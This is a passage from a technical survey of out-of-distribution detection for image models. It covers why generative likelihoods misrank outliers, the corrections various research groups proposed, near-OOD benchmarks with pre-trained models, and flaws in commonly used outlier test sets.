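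The test also failed on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, flagging only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches of 150 images. Nalisnick and colleagues attributed this to CIFAR-10 being a subset of CIFAR-100, but it is not, since the two datasets have different classes. A simpler explanation is that their photographs have similar likelihoods.

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, tried a version for single images, scoring each by how far its log-likelihood was from the average. With a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 84.5% on SVHN and 57.6% on CIFAR-100. On CelebA the two-sided test did worse than the plain likelihood, with 45.8% against 62.1%. Their comparison with published methods lists AUROCs of 42% on SVHN and 14% on MNIST for the original test. These figures match the shares of two-image batches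 in the table above, which are not AUROCs, so the comparison makes the test look worse than it was.

### An ensemble that should not have worked

Choi and colleagues trained five generative models from different starting points and scored each image with the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion (WAIC):

WAIC(x) = average of log p(x) over the models − variance of log p(x) over the models

The models in an ensemble should agree on images like their training data and disagree on others, so the variance across the models penalises unfamiliar images. With Glow models trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC rose from 7.5% for a single model to 100% on SVHN, and from 75.6% to 99.7% on CelebA. With VAEs trained on FashionMNIST, the AUROC on MNIST rose from 42.3% to 76.6%. The AUROC on upside-down CIFAR-10 photographs stayed at chance.

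Choi's team were puzzled by WAIC's success. When they fitted an ensemble of normal distributions to samples, WAIC fell steadily with distance from the origin, as the density does, so it rated the origin highest and did not flag it as atypical. They suggested that SVHN likelihoods might be very sensitive to a model's starting point and settings.

Other groups did not get the same results. Nalisnick's team computed WAIC with five of their own Glows, and the SVHN scores overlapped with CIFAR-10's or exceeded them. They tried the optimiser and early-stopping rule that Choi's team had used, and neither changed the result. *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ren, Liu et al., 2019) reported an AUROC of only 22.1% for WAIC on FashionMNIST against MNIST, with five PixelCNN++ models.

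Part of the discrepancy could come from the units, because WAIC subtracts a variance from a mean. Suppose an image has a mean negative log-likelihood of 7,400 nats across the models, with a standard deviation of 50 nats. The variance is then 2,500, a third of the mean. In bits per dimension, the mean is about 3.5 and the variance about 0.0006, so the correction is negligible.

### Dividing by a background model

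Ren's team argued that an image has a background part x_B and a semantic part x_S, and that the background dominates the likelihood. In their experiment on FashionMNIST and MNIST, the share of black pixels in an image had a correlation of 0.85 with its log-likelihood. Digits have more black around them than clothes do, so they get higher likelihoods.

Their repair uses a second model, p_0, with the same architecture. It learns from copies of the training images in which a random 10% to 20% or so of the pixel values have been replaced, which destroys most of the content but keeps the general statistics. The score is the log of the likelihood ratio:

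LLR(x) = log p(x) − log p_0(x)

If the two parts are independent and both models fit the background equally well, the background terms cancel:

LLR(x) ≈ log p(x_S) − log p_0(x_S)

For example, both models might assign a picture of a coat −200 nats for its background, while p assigns −900 for the coat itself and p_0 assigns −1,100. Both might assign a picture of a digit −100 for its background and −500 for its strokes. The digit then has the higher raw log-likelihood under p, at −600 against −1,100, but the coat has the higher log-likelihood ratio, at 200 against 0. In Ren's experiment, the ratios for digits clustered around zero, and those for clothes were mostly positive.

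The AUROC rose from 8.9% to 99.4% on FashionMNIST against MNIST, and from 9.5% to 93.0% on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. The method needs outliers to set the share of replaced pixels and the strength of a penalty on the model's weights. Ren's team used NotMNIST for the first pair and greyscale CIFAR-10 images for the second, so they did not tune on the test outliers.

They also built a harder test from bacterial DNA. The model was trained on ten classes of bacteria known before 2011. The tuning outliers were 60 classes discovered between 2011 and 2016, and the test outliers were 60 classes discovered after 2016. The raw likelihood mainly reflected the proportion of the bases G and C in a sequence, and its AUROC was 62.6%. The likelihood ratio reached 75.5%, compared with 69.5% for an ensemble of 20 classifiers and 52.5% for the Mahalanobis detector. Classes that were genetically closer to the training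 bacteria tended to be harder to detect.

### Subtracting the size of a compressed file

Serrà's team compared the likelihoods of twelve image sets under a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10. Single-colour squares ranked highest, followed by greyscale characters and clothes on black backgrounds, and random noise ranked last. In a controlled experiment, they averaged noise images over increasingly large blocks of pixels, and the likelihood rose at each step.

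They measured an image's complexity as L(x), the size in bits of a losslessly compressed file divided by the number of pixel values. Among models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between this size and the log-likelihood was −0.90 or stronger. File size alone, with larger files counted as outliers, gave an AUROC of 7.7% on SVHN, almost the same as Glow's 8.3%. Their score subtracts the file size from the model's bits per dimension:

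S(x) = −log₂ p(x)/D − L(x)

A high S marks an outlier. A compressor that produces an n-bit file implicitly gives the image a probability of 2^−n, so S is also a likelihood ratio, with a general-purpose compressor in place of Ren's background model. Computing S requires no second network and no outliers.

With FLIF, the strongest of the three compressors, S raised Glow's AUROC to 95.0% on SVHN, 86.3% on CelebA and 93.1% on traffic signs. On CIFAR-100, the AUROC was 73.6% with Glow and 53.5% with PixelCNN++. The ID images in this comparison came from the training set, so these figures need correcting. CIFAR-10 test images scored 61.8% against the training images with Glow and 51.4% with PixelCNN++, where 50% is chance. Roughly half of Glow's gain over chance on CIFAR-100 may therefore reflect only that the model was not trained on those images.

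Serrà's team call the score parameter-free, but the choice of compressor matters. For a Glow trained on FashionMNIST, the AUROC on MNIST was 99.7% with FLIF, 84.1% with PNG and 49.3% with JPEG2000. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, JPEG2000 did best (97.4%) and PNG worst (78.7%). An operator could reasonably choose the compressor that makes the smallest files, which requires no outliers, but on SVHN that would not have been the best choice.

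### Likelihood regret

Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020) reported in *Likelihood Regret* that the ratio and complexity scores worked much less well with VAEs. They attributed this partly to VAE likelihoods being closer together. Their VAE gave CIFAR-10 4.12 bits per dimension and SVHN 3.63, a gap of about half a bit, compared with 1.4 bits for their Glow model.

A VAE's encoder converts an image into a mean and a variance for its code, which its decoder then uses to rebuild the image. The likelihood bound is

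ELBO = average log-probability of the image given its code − KL(code distribution, prior)

where the prior is a fixed distribution over codes. For each test image, Xiao's team kept the decoder as it was and searched for the mean and variance that gave this one image the highest bound. Likelihood regret is the improvement:

LR(x) = ELBO with the best code for x − ELBO with the encoder's code

The encoder has learned to produce good codes for images like the training data, so the search should improve those codes only a little. It has more room to improve the code for an unfamiliar image. In tests on 1,000 images per dataset, the AUROC rose from 16.5% to 99.9% on FashionMNIST against MNIST, and from 16.1% to 87.6% on CIFAR-10 against SVHN.

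The method requires an optimisation run for every image. It also depends on the VAE's bottleneck, because a model that could adapt all its weights to one image would soon give almost any image a very high likelihood.

The table collects the AUROCs on the pairs the groups had in common. A dash means that the source gives no AUROC.

| Score | Model | FashionMNIST against MNIST | CIFAR-10 against SVHN | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 |
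|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sided likelihood, single images (Serrà and colleagues) | Glow | – | 84.5% | 57.6% |
| WAIC (Choi and colleagues) | VAE; Glow for CIFAR-10 | 76.6% | 100% | – |
| WAIC (Ren and colleagues) | PixelCNN++ | 22.1% | – | – |
| Ratio to a background model (Ren and colleagues) | PixelCNN++ | 99.4% | 93.0% | – |
| Complexity correction (Serrà and colleagues) | Glow | 99.8% | 95.0% | 73.6% |
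| Complexity correction (Serrà and colleagues) | PixelCNN++ | 96.7% | 92.9% | 53.5% |
| Likelihood regret (Xiao and colleagues) | VAE | 99.9% | 87.6% | – |

The failure became known through the first two pairs, and a new score had to succeed on them to count as a repair. Serrà's team tested the widest range of outliers, and their results were weakest on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet.

### Entropy

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, took the formula that links likelihood to the Kullback–Leibler divergence and applied it to any dataset q, not only the training data:

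average of log p(x) over q = −KL(q, p) − entropy of q

The first term on the right measures how badly the model p fits the dataset, and the entropy measures how varied the dataset is. A less varied set of outliers can therefore score higher than the training data even though the model fits them worse. The variance explanation of the reversal is a special case, because a normal distribution with less variance also has less entropy.

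The bits per dimension that Nalisnick and colleagues published in 2018 give a rough idea of how much entropy and model fit each contribute. No model can average fewer bits on a dataset than the dataset's entropy, so the average for a Glow trained on that dataset is an upper estimate of the entropy. These estimates are 3.464 bits per dimension for CIFAR-10 and 2.057 for SVHN. If both are exact, SVHN has an advantage of 1.407 from its lower entropy. The CIFAR-10 model averaged 2.389 on SVHN, a penalty of 0.332 for the worse fit. That penalty would have to be more than four times as large for SVHN's house numbers to have a lower average log-likelihood than CIFAR-10's photographs.

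The same algebra shows why ratios help. Averaged over q, the entropy cancels:

average of [log p(x) − log p_0(x)] over q = KL(q, p_0) − KL(q, p)

Outliers get a low ratio when the background model or compressor fits them at least about as well as the trained model does. This seems to hold for house numbers but may not for CIFAR-100, because a model of CIFAR-10 photographs is also a good model of other photographs. Serrà's PixelCNN++ assigned 2.27 bits per dimension to CIFAR-100 images and 2.21 to new CIFAR-10 images. The two sets also compress about equally well (file size gives an AUROC of 48.3%), so there is no difference in complexity to correct.

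### High density, little probability

Kamkari and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, argue that outliers can occupy regions of high density that are so small they contain very little probability. The figures above fit this account well. A dataset with an entropy of b bits per dimension behaves roughly like 2^(3,072 · b) equally likely images, so there are about 2^10,641 images for CIFAR-10 and 2^6,319 for SVHN. The CIFAR-10 model gives a typical house number a probability of about 2^−7,339, far higher than the 2^−10,641 it gives a typical photograph. But there are so few house numbers that together they receive a probability of only about 2^(6,319 − 7,339) = 2^−1,020. This agrees with the observation by Nalisnick's team that samples from a CIFAR-10 model never look like house numbers.

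A region can have a very high density and still hold little probability if images in it can vary in only a few independent directions without leaving the data that the model describes. To detect such regions, Kamkari's team estimate the local intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of these directions. Their detector flags an input if its likelihood is low, or if its likelihood is high and its intrinsic dimension is low. The second condition targets images of house numbers and flat squares. It should help less with CIFAR-100, whose photographs presumably vary in about as many ways as CIFAR-10's.

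### Would a perfect model fail too?

Two papers give explanations of the failure that seem to conflict. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) attributes the failure to errors in the model. The typical-set explanation assumes that the outliers lie where the true training distribution has high density, but the process that produced CIFAR-10 presumably never produces house numbers. If so, a perfect model would give them zero density.

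A small error in the model is enough to cause this failure. Imagine a model that is 99.9% the true CIFAR-10 distribution and 0.1% the true SVHN distribution. Its log-likelihood on CIFAR-10 images would be at most 0.001 nats per image lower than a perfect model's, a negligible difference in a total of thousands of nats. Yet its log-likelihood on house numbers would be only 10 bits lower than a perfect SVHN model's and, on the estimates above, about 4,300 bits higher than its own on photographs. Training therefore does little to remove such an error, which may be why better image models have not ended the problem. Real Glow models are not mixtures of this kind, since they would then generate about one house number in every thousand samples, but a far smaller error is enough.

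Other evidence also points to errors in the models. Choi's team found that Glow placed CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA images at average distances of 42 to 54 from the origin of its latent space. The model's samples come from a shell at a distance of 55.4, so even the training data lay inside that shell. Nalisnick's team found that the typicality test flagged every NotMNIST batch of 25 images when they estimated the entropy from a FashionMNIST Glow's training images, but no batches when they estimated it from the model's samples. An accurate model's samples would have had likelihoods similar to those of its training images.

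Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that even a perfect density model can fail to detect anomalies, because density depends on the choice of coordinates. For example, if x lies between 0 and 1 with density 2x, then 0.1 has density 0.2 and 0.9 has density 1.8, so a density threshold would flag 0.1 first. Recording y = x² instead loses no information, but y has density 1 everywhere, so a threshold cannot separate any point from another. With y = x⁴, the density is 50 at the point that was 0.1 and about 0.6 at the point that was 0.9, so the order is reversed even though the model is exact in all three cases.

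The two arguments are compatible because they concern different outliers. A change of coordinates cannot turn zero density into positive density, so a perfect model can still detect inputs that the training distribution never produces, which probably include house numbers. Le Lan and Dinh's argument applies to inputs that are possible but rare, such as an unusual photograph of a dog.

The coordinate argument also has less force for models that assign probabilities to 8-bit images, such as PixelCNN, since recoding a finite list of images leaves their probabilities unchanged. These models also show the reversal, so the choice of coordinates can't be its only cause. A change of coordinates doesn't affect likelihood ratios, because it multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels. Ren's score and likelihood regret therefore don't depend on the coordinates, but WAIC and the typicality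 test do.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath also prove that no method can guarantee better-than-chance detection without assumptions about which outliers matter. A correction for complexity, for example, assumes that the outliers differ from the training data in more than their complexity.

### What the models learn

The explanations so far do not account for why a network trained on animals and vehicles fits house numbers so well. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, found that flows learn local correlations between pixels and general ways of converting images into latent codes, neither of which is specific to the training images. In a smooth picture each pixel resembles its neighbours, so a network that has learned to predict pixels from their neighbours can predict them well whatever the picture shows.

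Serrà's experiment with noise supports this. Averaging noise over blocks made neighbouring pixels equal and raised the likelihood, although the images looked no more like CIFAR-10. The chance-level results on upside-down photographs also fit, since turning a picture upside down leaves most local correlations unchanged. A flow's coupling layers cannot be the whole cause, because PixelCNNs and VAEs show the same reversal without them. However, a PixelCNN also predicts each pixel from others, many of them nearby.

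If local correlations are the problem, a model of something other than pixels should do better. Kirichenko's team reported that flows detect outliers better when trained on features from a pre-trained network. In 2025, Ding and colleagues took a similar approach with a diffusion model of features.

### Diffusion models and recent detectors

Early detectors built on diffusion models added noise to a test image, used the model to remove it, and measured how far the result was from the original, on the assumption that outliers would change much more. This assumption had already failed for VAEs, which Xiao's team found could reconstruct outliers surprisingly well. A diffusion model restores almost any image if very little noise is added, but changes even ID images if a great deal is added.

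*Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) returned to likelihood, using diffusion models. Their likelihood bound is a sum of terms, one for each noise level, and image complexity strongly affected the low-noise terms. This is plausible, since at low noise the model has only fine detail left to restore, which is harder to predict in a busy picture than in a flat one. The paper proposes a "Complexity Corrected Likelihood Ratio", which extends the reasoning behind the earlier ratios to diffusion models, and reports results comparable to the best generative detectors of the time.

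Even when repaired, likelihood-based detectors do worse than classifiers on near-OOD data. For CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, the plain MSP baseline reached an AUROC of 87.9% in Hendrycks's experiments. Serrà's correction reached 73.6% with Glow, even though it was tested with training images as the ID data, which gave it an advantage. Outlier exposure brought PixelCNN++ to 68.5% on this pair and 75.8% on SVHN. Generative models trained on pixels lack the labels from which a classifier learns which differences between photographs matter.

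Recent work has not settled the question. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) concludes that density estimation and generative models "have their own fundamental limitations". Ding's team model features from a pre-trained network, so their results depend partly on that network's training data. If that data already included the kinds of object that serve as outliers, the detector has the same advantage as one trained with outlier exposure.

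## Tests with similar outliers, and faults in the older outlier sets

ODIN, the Mahalanobis detector and the corrected likelihoods were all much better at detecting house numbers or shrunken photographs than new classes of similar-looking pictures (near-OOD data). From 2019, researchers built tests that separate a change of content from a change of style, and tried larger models, new scores and better classifiers on near-OOD data. Others examined the older outlier sets and found that some were easier than they seemed and others contained classes the models had been trained on.

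### Holding out one class at a time

Ahmed and Courville (2019) argued in *Detecting semantic anomalies* that noise, scenes and house numbers are poor tests for an object classifier, because low-level image statistics are enough to tell them from CIFAR-10. An object classifier should cope with a different camera or compression setting, so in their view a detector should flag only semantic changes. What counts as semantic depends on the task. A kitchen with a bed in it is an anomaly for a scene classifier, but an object classifier should still recognise the bed.

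One test used nine of CIFAR-10's ten classes to train classifiers and the tenth as the outliers, repeating this for every class. All the images come from one collection, so differences in camera, size and compression can't help the detector much. Repeating the test for every class also makes the results less likely to depend on one split that happens to favour a method.

They reported average precision instead of AUROC because new species and new pathogens are rare in practice. Average precision is the share of a detector's alarms that are correct, averaged over the thresholds at which it catches additional outliers. A random detector's average precision equals the share of outliers in the test set, which is 10% here.

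MSP averaged 34.9%, and ODIN, with its settings fixed in advance, averaged 36.6%. The results varied a lot between classes. MSP scored 49.1% when deer were the outliers but only 14.1% when automobiles were, probably because trucks were still among the known classes.

Ahmed and Courville then added a second training task, predicting how far an image had been rotated. They expected this to make the network rely more on shapes and less on textures. MSP's average precision rose from 34.9% to 40.2% on CIFAR-10, and from 21.1% to 24.4% on STL-10, another set of ten animal and vehicle classes.

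The gains were smaller on the finer distinctions that motivated the work. MSP rose from 23.9% to 24.7% with 12 breeds of hound from ImageNet, from 21.5% to 21.7% with ten kinds of car, and from 21.2% to 22.9% with six kinds of spider, where guessing gives 16.7%.

### Changing content and style separately

Holding out a class tests only semantic shift. Hsu and colleagues varied content and style independently in their DomainNet experiment. They trained on photographs of some classes and tested on photographs of the left-out classes, which differ from the training data only in content; sketches of the training classes, which differ only in style; and sketches of the left-out classes, which differ in both.

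The table shows AUROCs for four detectors that used no outlier samples. It includes CIFAR-100 against SVHN, a far-OOD pair from the same paper, for comparison.

| Detector | CIFAR-100 against SVHN | New classes, photographs | Same classes, sketches | New classes, sketches | Same classes, quick drawings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 78.1% | 75.1% | 75.5% | 81.8% | 78.8% |
| ODIN | 85.6% | 69.9% | 80.7% | 85.7% | 96.4% |
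| Mahalanobis | 89.9% | 53.6% | 59.5% | 60.4% | 67.4% |
| Generalized ODIN | 95.9% | 69.8% | 84.5% | 89.1% | 96.9% |

Hsu's team concluded that semantic shift alone is the hardest to detect. MSP's scores differed only slightly, at 75.1% on new classes and 75.5% on sketches. The pattern is much clearer for ODIN and Generalized ODIN, which were meant to improve on MSP. Both beat it whenever the style changed but did worse than MSP when only the classes changed.

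The Mahalanobis detector had the largest drop. With the threshold set to accept 95% of ID images, it caught 5.1% of the photographs of new classes, compared with the 5% that random guessing would catch. It still detected Gaussian noise with an AUROC of 99.9%. This version gave every layer equal weight, so tuning the weights on real outliers might have improved its results, but operators usually have no real outliers to tune on.

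The comparison with SVHN is loose, because the CIFAR classifier was a DenseNet and the DomainNet classifier was a ResNet trained on larger images. The experiment also used one fixed division of the classes, which Ahmed and Courville advise against. Generalized ODIN's 96.9% on quick drawings is a good score only if the classifier should refuse to label a drawing of a known object. By Ahmed and Courville's standard, each such refusal is a mistake.

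### Measuring how confusable two datasets are

Calling a pair "near" or "far" is partly a matter of judgement. Winkens and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*, used a measure called confusion log probability, based on how often classifiers mistake outliers for ID classes. *Understanding the properties and limitations of contrastive learning for Out-of-Distribution detection* (2022) applies it class by class. For an outlier x, an ensemble of N classifiers gives ID class k the average probability

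c_k(x) = (1/N) · sum over classifiers j of p^j(k | x)

and the confusion for class k is

CLP_k = log(average of c_k(x) over the outliers)

Summing c_k(x) over all the ID classes before averaging gives a single number for the pair. That number is meaningful only if the classifiers are also trained on the outlier classes, because a classifier trained only on the ID classes gives those ID classes a total probability of 1 for any input. If the outliers get a total ID probability of 5% on average, the measure is −3.0. If they get 0.01%, it is −9.2, and the pair is far easier.

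The measure averages the probabilities before taking the logarithm, so a few very confusing images can dominate the score. A set scores −4.6 if every outlier gets a probability of 1%, but also if one outlier in a hundred gets 100% and the rest get zero. The measure also needs labelled outliers, so experimenters can use it to describe a test, but operators cannot use it to prepare for unknown inputs.

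Winkens's team also tried to improve near-OOD detection through contrastive training, which teaches a network to give similar features to altered copies of one picture and different features to different pictures. The gap between near and far pairs stayed large. Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan reported in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) that the best published AUROCs were close to 99% for CIFAR-100 against SVHN, a far pair, and around 85% for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, a near pair.

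### Large pre-trained models

Fort's team reached 96% on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 by starting from a much larger model. They used vision transformers, networks that process an image as a sequence of patches, already trained to classify the full ImageNet collection. They continued the training on CIFAR-100 (fine-tuning) and applied two existing scores, MSP and the Mahalanobis distance on the last features before the logits. They used no outliers in this step.

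The table gives AUROCs for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10. BiT is a pre-trained ResNet, and MLP-Mixer is a network without the attention mechanism that transformers use.

| Pre-trained model | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | AUROC, Mahalanobis | AUROC, MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiT, smaller | 87.01% | 81.71% | 81.15% |
| BiT, larger | 91.55% | 90.10% | 83.69% |
| MLP-Mixer | 90.40% | 95.31% | 90.22% |
| Vision transformer | 90.95% | 95.53% | 91.89% |
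| Vision transformer, fine-tuning stopped early | 88.71% | 93.05% | 88.82% |
| Vision transformer, pre-trained without labels | 88.95% | 88.78% | 81.25% |

A hybrid of a ResNet and a transformer gave the best result, 96.23%. Scores on the far-OOD sets, SVHN and Textures, were about 98% or higher. Fort and colleagues also tried the CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 task by eye, picking out the CIFAR-10 images, and scored about 96%, though they do not claim that this is the best a person could do.

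Pre-training had already shown the model many of the outlier classes. ImageNet's usual 1,000 categories include cabs, jeeps and minivans, and TinyImageNet, which is drawn from them, includes dogs, cats, frogs and birds. The network had therefore almost certainly learned to recognise at least five of CIFAR-10's ten classes. This is weaker than outlier exposure, because the network was not trained to treat those classes as outliers, but it probably had features suited to telling a car from the classes in CIFAR-100.

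The experiments give mixed evidence on how much this matters. Labels in pre-training clearly helped. The transformer that learned without them reached about the same accuracy as the one stopped early, but its AUROC was 4.3 points lower with the Mahalanobis distance and 7.6 points lower with MSP. But seeing the classes in pre-training was not enough, since the smaller BiT model learned from the same labelled collection and scored only 81.7%, below the earlier best of 85%.

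The genomics task of Ren and colleagues, in which the outliers are newly discovered bacteria, is a cleaner test. Fort's team pre-trained a transformer to predict hidden letters in DNA sequences. The sequences came from the known bacteria and the tuning outliers, but not from the test outliers, which were discovered later. With the Mahalanobis distance, AUROC rose from 64.8% for an earlier network to 77.5%. Pre-training can therefore help with classes that were absent from the pre-training data, though the result is far below the 96% on images.

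Fort's team also tried using more knowledge of the outliers, training a small classifier on the network's features with a few labelled images from each outlier class. One image from each CIFAR-10 class raised the AUROC to 98.7%, and ten raised it to 99.5%. This method helps an operator who has already caught some outliers and wants to catch more like them, but it again trains on the test outliers' own classes.

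The other experiment used CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions from the internet, which can compare a picture with any piece of text. Given only the names of the CIFAR-100 classes, CLIP detected SVHN with an AUROC of 93.1% and CIFAR-10 with 69.5%. Adding the ten CIFAR-10 class names as possible answers raised the CIFAR-10 score to 94.7%, and adding the single word "number" raised the SVHN score to 99.7%. These additions required no outlier images, but they did require names for the expected outliers in advance.

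### Subtracting a background distance

In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) kept the Mahalanobis distance and changed what it measures. Let D_c(x) be the squared distance of an image's features f(x) from the mean of class c, using the covariance Σ that all classes share. They also fitted one normal distribution to the whole training set, ignoring the classes, with mean μ_0 and covariance Σ_0:

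D_0(x) = (f(x) − μ_0)ᵀ Σ_0⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_0)

The relative Mahalanobis score is then

R(x) = max_c [ −(D_c(x) − D_0(x)) ]

The subtraction helps because most directions in the feature space carry little information about the class. Suppose there are 504 independent directions, each with variance 1 within a class. In 503 of them all classes have the same mean, and in the last there are two classes, centred at −5 and +5. The squared distance of an ordinary ID image from its own class averages 504, with a standard deviation of about 32. An outlier that looks normal in the 503 directions but sits at 0 in the last, halfway between the classes, gets 25 of its squared distance from that last direction, compared with an average of 1 for an ID image. The difference of 24 is smaller than the standard deviation of 32, so the AUROC is only about 70%.

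In the 503 shared directions, the background distribution has the same mean and variance as the classes, so these directions' contributions to D_c and D_0 cancel. In the last direction, the background variance is 26, with 1 from the variance within each class and 25 from the separation of the two class means. The outlier's score, D_c − D_0, is 25 − 0 = 25. An ID image scores 0 on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.4, so the score separates the two almost perfectly.

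Apart from constants, D_c − D_0 is the log ratio of two normal densities, one for the background and one for the class. Ren's earlier likelihood ratio is based on the same reasoning, but with pixels instead of features.

The subtraction may also make some outliers harder to detect. Kamoi and Kobayashi had found that the directions a CIFAR-10 classifier hardly uses were better than the others for detecting SVHN. If an outlier is unusual only in those directions, D_c and D_0 rise by similar amounts, and the subtraction removes much of the evidence. The relative distance therefore works better for outliers that fall between the known classes than for outliers that are unusual in ways unrelated to those classes.

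### Is a better classifier enough?

Some of the improvement in near-OOD detection may come simply from better classifiers. In *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2022) studied open-set recognition, the task of classifying known classes while rejecting unknown ones. They reported that a model's ability to reject unknown classes correlates closely with its accuracy on known classes. This suggests that a well-trained classifier with a simple score can compete with specialised methods.

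A plausible reason for the link between accuracy and detection is that features that separate similar known classes, such as cats and dogs, may also separate either from a fox. Ahmed and Courville's second training task improved detection and raised accuracy on STL-10 from 85.8% to 89.9%. In Fort's experiments, fine-tuning the transformer to completion raised accuracy from 88.7% to 91.0% and MSP's AUROC from 88.8% to 91.9%.

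But accuracy is an unreliable guide when comparing different kinds of network. Fort's larger BiT model was more accurate than the early-stopped transformer (91.6% against 88.7%), but its MSP score was five points lower. The transformer pre-trained without labels matched the early-stopped one in accuracy, yet its MSP score was 7.6 points lower. A correlation over many models can hold despite such reversals, but an operator can't use accuracy alone to choose between two particular models.

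Ahmed and Courville also found that hiding a random square near the centre of each training image raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 96.0% to 96.3% without improving detection. MSP's average precision fell from 34.9% to 34.4%. That drop is within the variation between runs, so the result shows only that a more accurate classifier need not be a better detector.

If accuracy accounts for much of the gain, two detectors can be compared fairly only when they use the same classifier, or at least equally accurate ones. Many training methods change both the classifier and the score, so a paper that reports only the final AUROC does not show which change produced the gain.

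### Traces of resizing

Flaws in the tests complicated all these comparisons. Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *CSI* that the widely used versions of LSUN and TinyImageNet, resized to 32 by 32 pixels, contain artefacts from the resizing. A detector can pick up these artefacts without learning anything about what the pictures show.

If a row of pixels alternates between black and white, averaging each pair of neighbours shrinks it to an even grey, but keeping only every second pixel turns it solid black or solid white. Shrinking a photograph by dropping pixels in this way leaves jagged edges and sharper jumps between neighbouring pixels than averaging does.

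Hsu's team tested both shrunken and cropped versions of the same scenes, and their results hint at the effect. With a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, the untuned Mahalanobis detector caught 82.6% of the shrunken LSUN pictures but only 31.6% of the cropped ones, while MSP caught 23.7% of the shrunken and 23.0% of the cropped. The Mahalanobis gap is consistent with a score that responds to traces of the shrinking, but a crop also shows only part of the scene, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of those traces.

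Shrunken LSUN and TinyImageNet images were among the main tests in the papers on ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector, so part of the large gains reported there may have come from detecting traces of the resizing.

### Known classes among the outliers

Other test sets counted some correct decisions as errors. Ahmed and Courville noticed that TinyImageNet contains dogs, cats, frogs and birds, all of which are CIFAR-10 classes. A detector that recognises a TinyImageNet cat and accepts it is therefore marked wrong. *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) raised the same objection and proposed labelling images by what they show instead of by the dataset they came from.

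The size of the distortion is easy to work out. Suppose a share c of the supposed outliers really belong to the ID classes and score just like other ID images. Each of them has an even chance of scoring below a random ID image, so a detector with an AUROC of A on the genuine outliers measures

(1 − c) · A + c · 50%

If c is 20%, a detector that separates the genuine outliers perfectly has an AUROC of 90% on the full outlier set, and one that scores 95% on the genuine outliers has 86%. A detector that ignores content and reacts to some quirk of the outlier dataset, with an AUROC of 92% on all its images, would rank above both. Contamination can therefore change the ranking of detectors as well as lower their scores.

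ImageNet had the same problem on a larger scale. The usual outlier sets for ImageNet classifiers come from iNaturalist (photographs of plants and animals), SUN and Places (both scenes) and Textures. ImageNet's 1,000 ID categories cover everyday things, so a photograph of a kitchen or a street is likely to contain some of them. *In or Out? Fixing ImageNet Out-of-Distribution Detection Evaluation* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) reported ImageNet objects in the usual test sets and introduced NINCO, a smaller set checked by hand for such objects. Detectors scored better once the ID objects were removed.

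Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2024) built another cleaned set, *ImageNet-OOD*, choosing images so that the classes change but the style hardly does. They reported that detectors were more sensitive to covariate shift than to semantic shift, and that newer methods improved little at detecting new classes. A weakness of cleaning is that people have to decide which borderline images to remove, and another team might decide differently.

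The older outlier sets still contain faults. In *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026), a paper mainly about whether detector rankings carry over to new data, De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues found the same photograph of an igloo in both the Places outlier set and ImageNet's validation images. The two files differ only in their encoding, and 72.9% of their colour values are identical.

They then measured how close the outliers come to ImageNet in general. For each of the 1,000 classes, they took 25 validation images as a reference gallery and another 25 as new ID images. Using CLIP's features, they computed each new image's highest similarity to any gallery image, and did the same for 5,000 images from each of the four outlier sets. At the threshold that accepts 95% of the new ID images, 93.7% to 99.3% of the supposed outliers also passed, and this similarity detected outliers about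 as well as chance.

De la Jara and colleagues say that the overlap does not estimate how many duplicates the sets contain. Nor does it make the sets useless. In their own tests on the same four sets, a CLIP detector that compares images with the names of the ImageNet classes had an FPR95 of 42.7%, so CLIP's features hold information that separates the outliers from ImageNet. The similarity test does undermine the label "far", because pictures in these sets often look as much like ImageNet as ImageNet's own pictures do. De la Jara's team instead chose the collection of outlier sets in *OpenOOD v1.5*, which leaves out SUN and Places and adds NINCO.

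### Grading outliers by degree

Cleaning an outlier set assumes that every image is clearly either an outlier or not. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* compares the difficulty of drawing this line to the puzzle of how many grains one can take from a heap of sand before it stops being a heap. ImageNet has a class for African elephants, and the larger ImageNet collection has a separate one for African bush elephants, which are hardly different. A picture labelled "athlete" may also show a T-shirt, which is one of the ID classes.

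The benchmark in that paper therefore grades images by their distance from ImageNet's 1,000 categories. It splits each CLIP feature vector into a semantic half and a covariate half. To find the split, the researchers trained a rotation of the feature space on pairs of short texts, some naming different objects in the same style and others naming the same object in different styles. They trained it to bring texts with the same object close together in the semantic half, and texts with the same style close together in the covariate half. CLIP aligns text with images, so they applied the same rotation to images.

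A check on ImageNet suggests that the split works fairly well. Classifying images by comparing them with class names was 70.1% accurate with the full features, 67.5% with the semantic half and 7.3% with the covariate half. Chance accuracy is 0.1%, so the covariate half still contains a little information about content.

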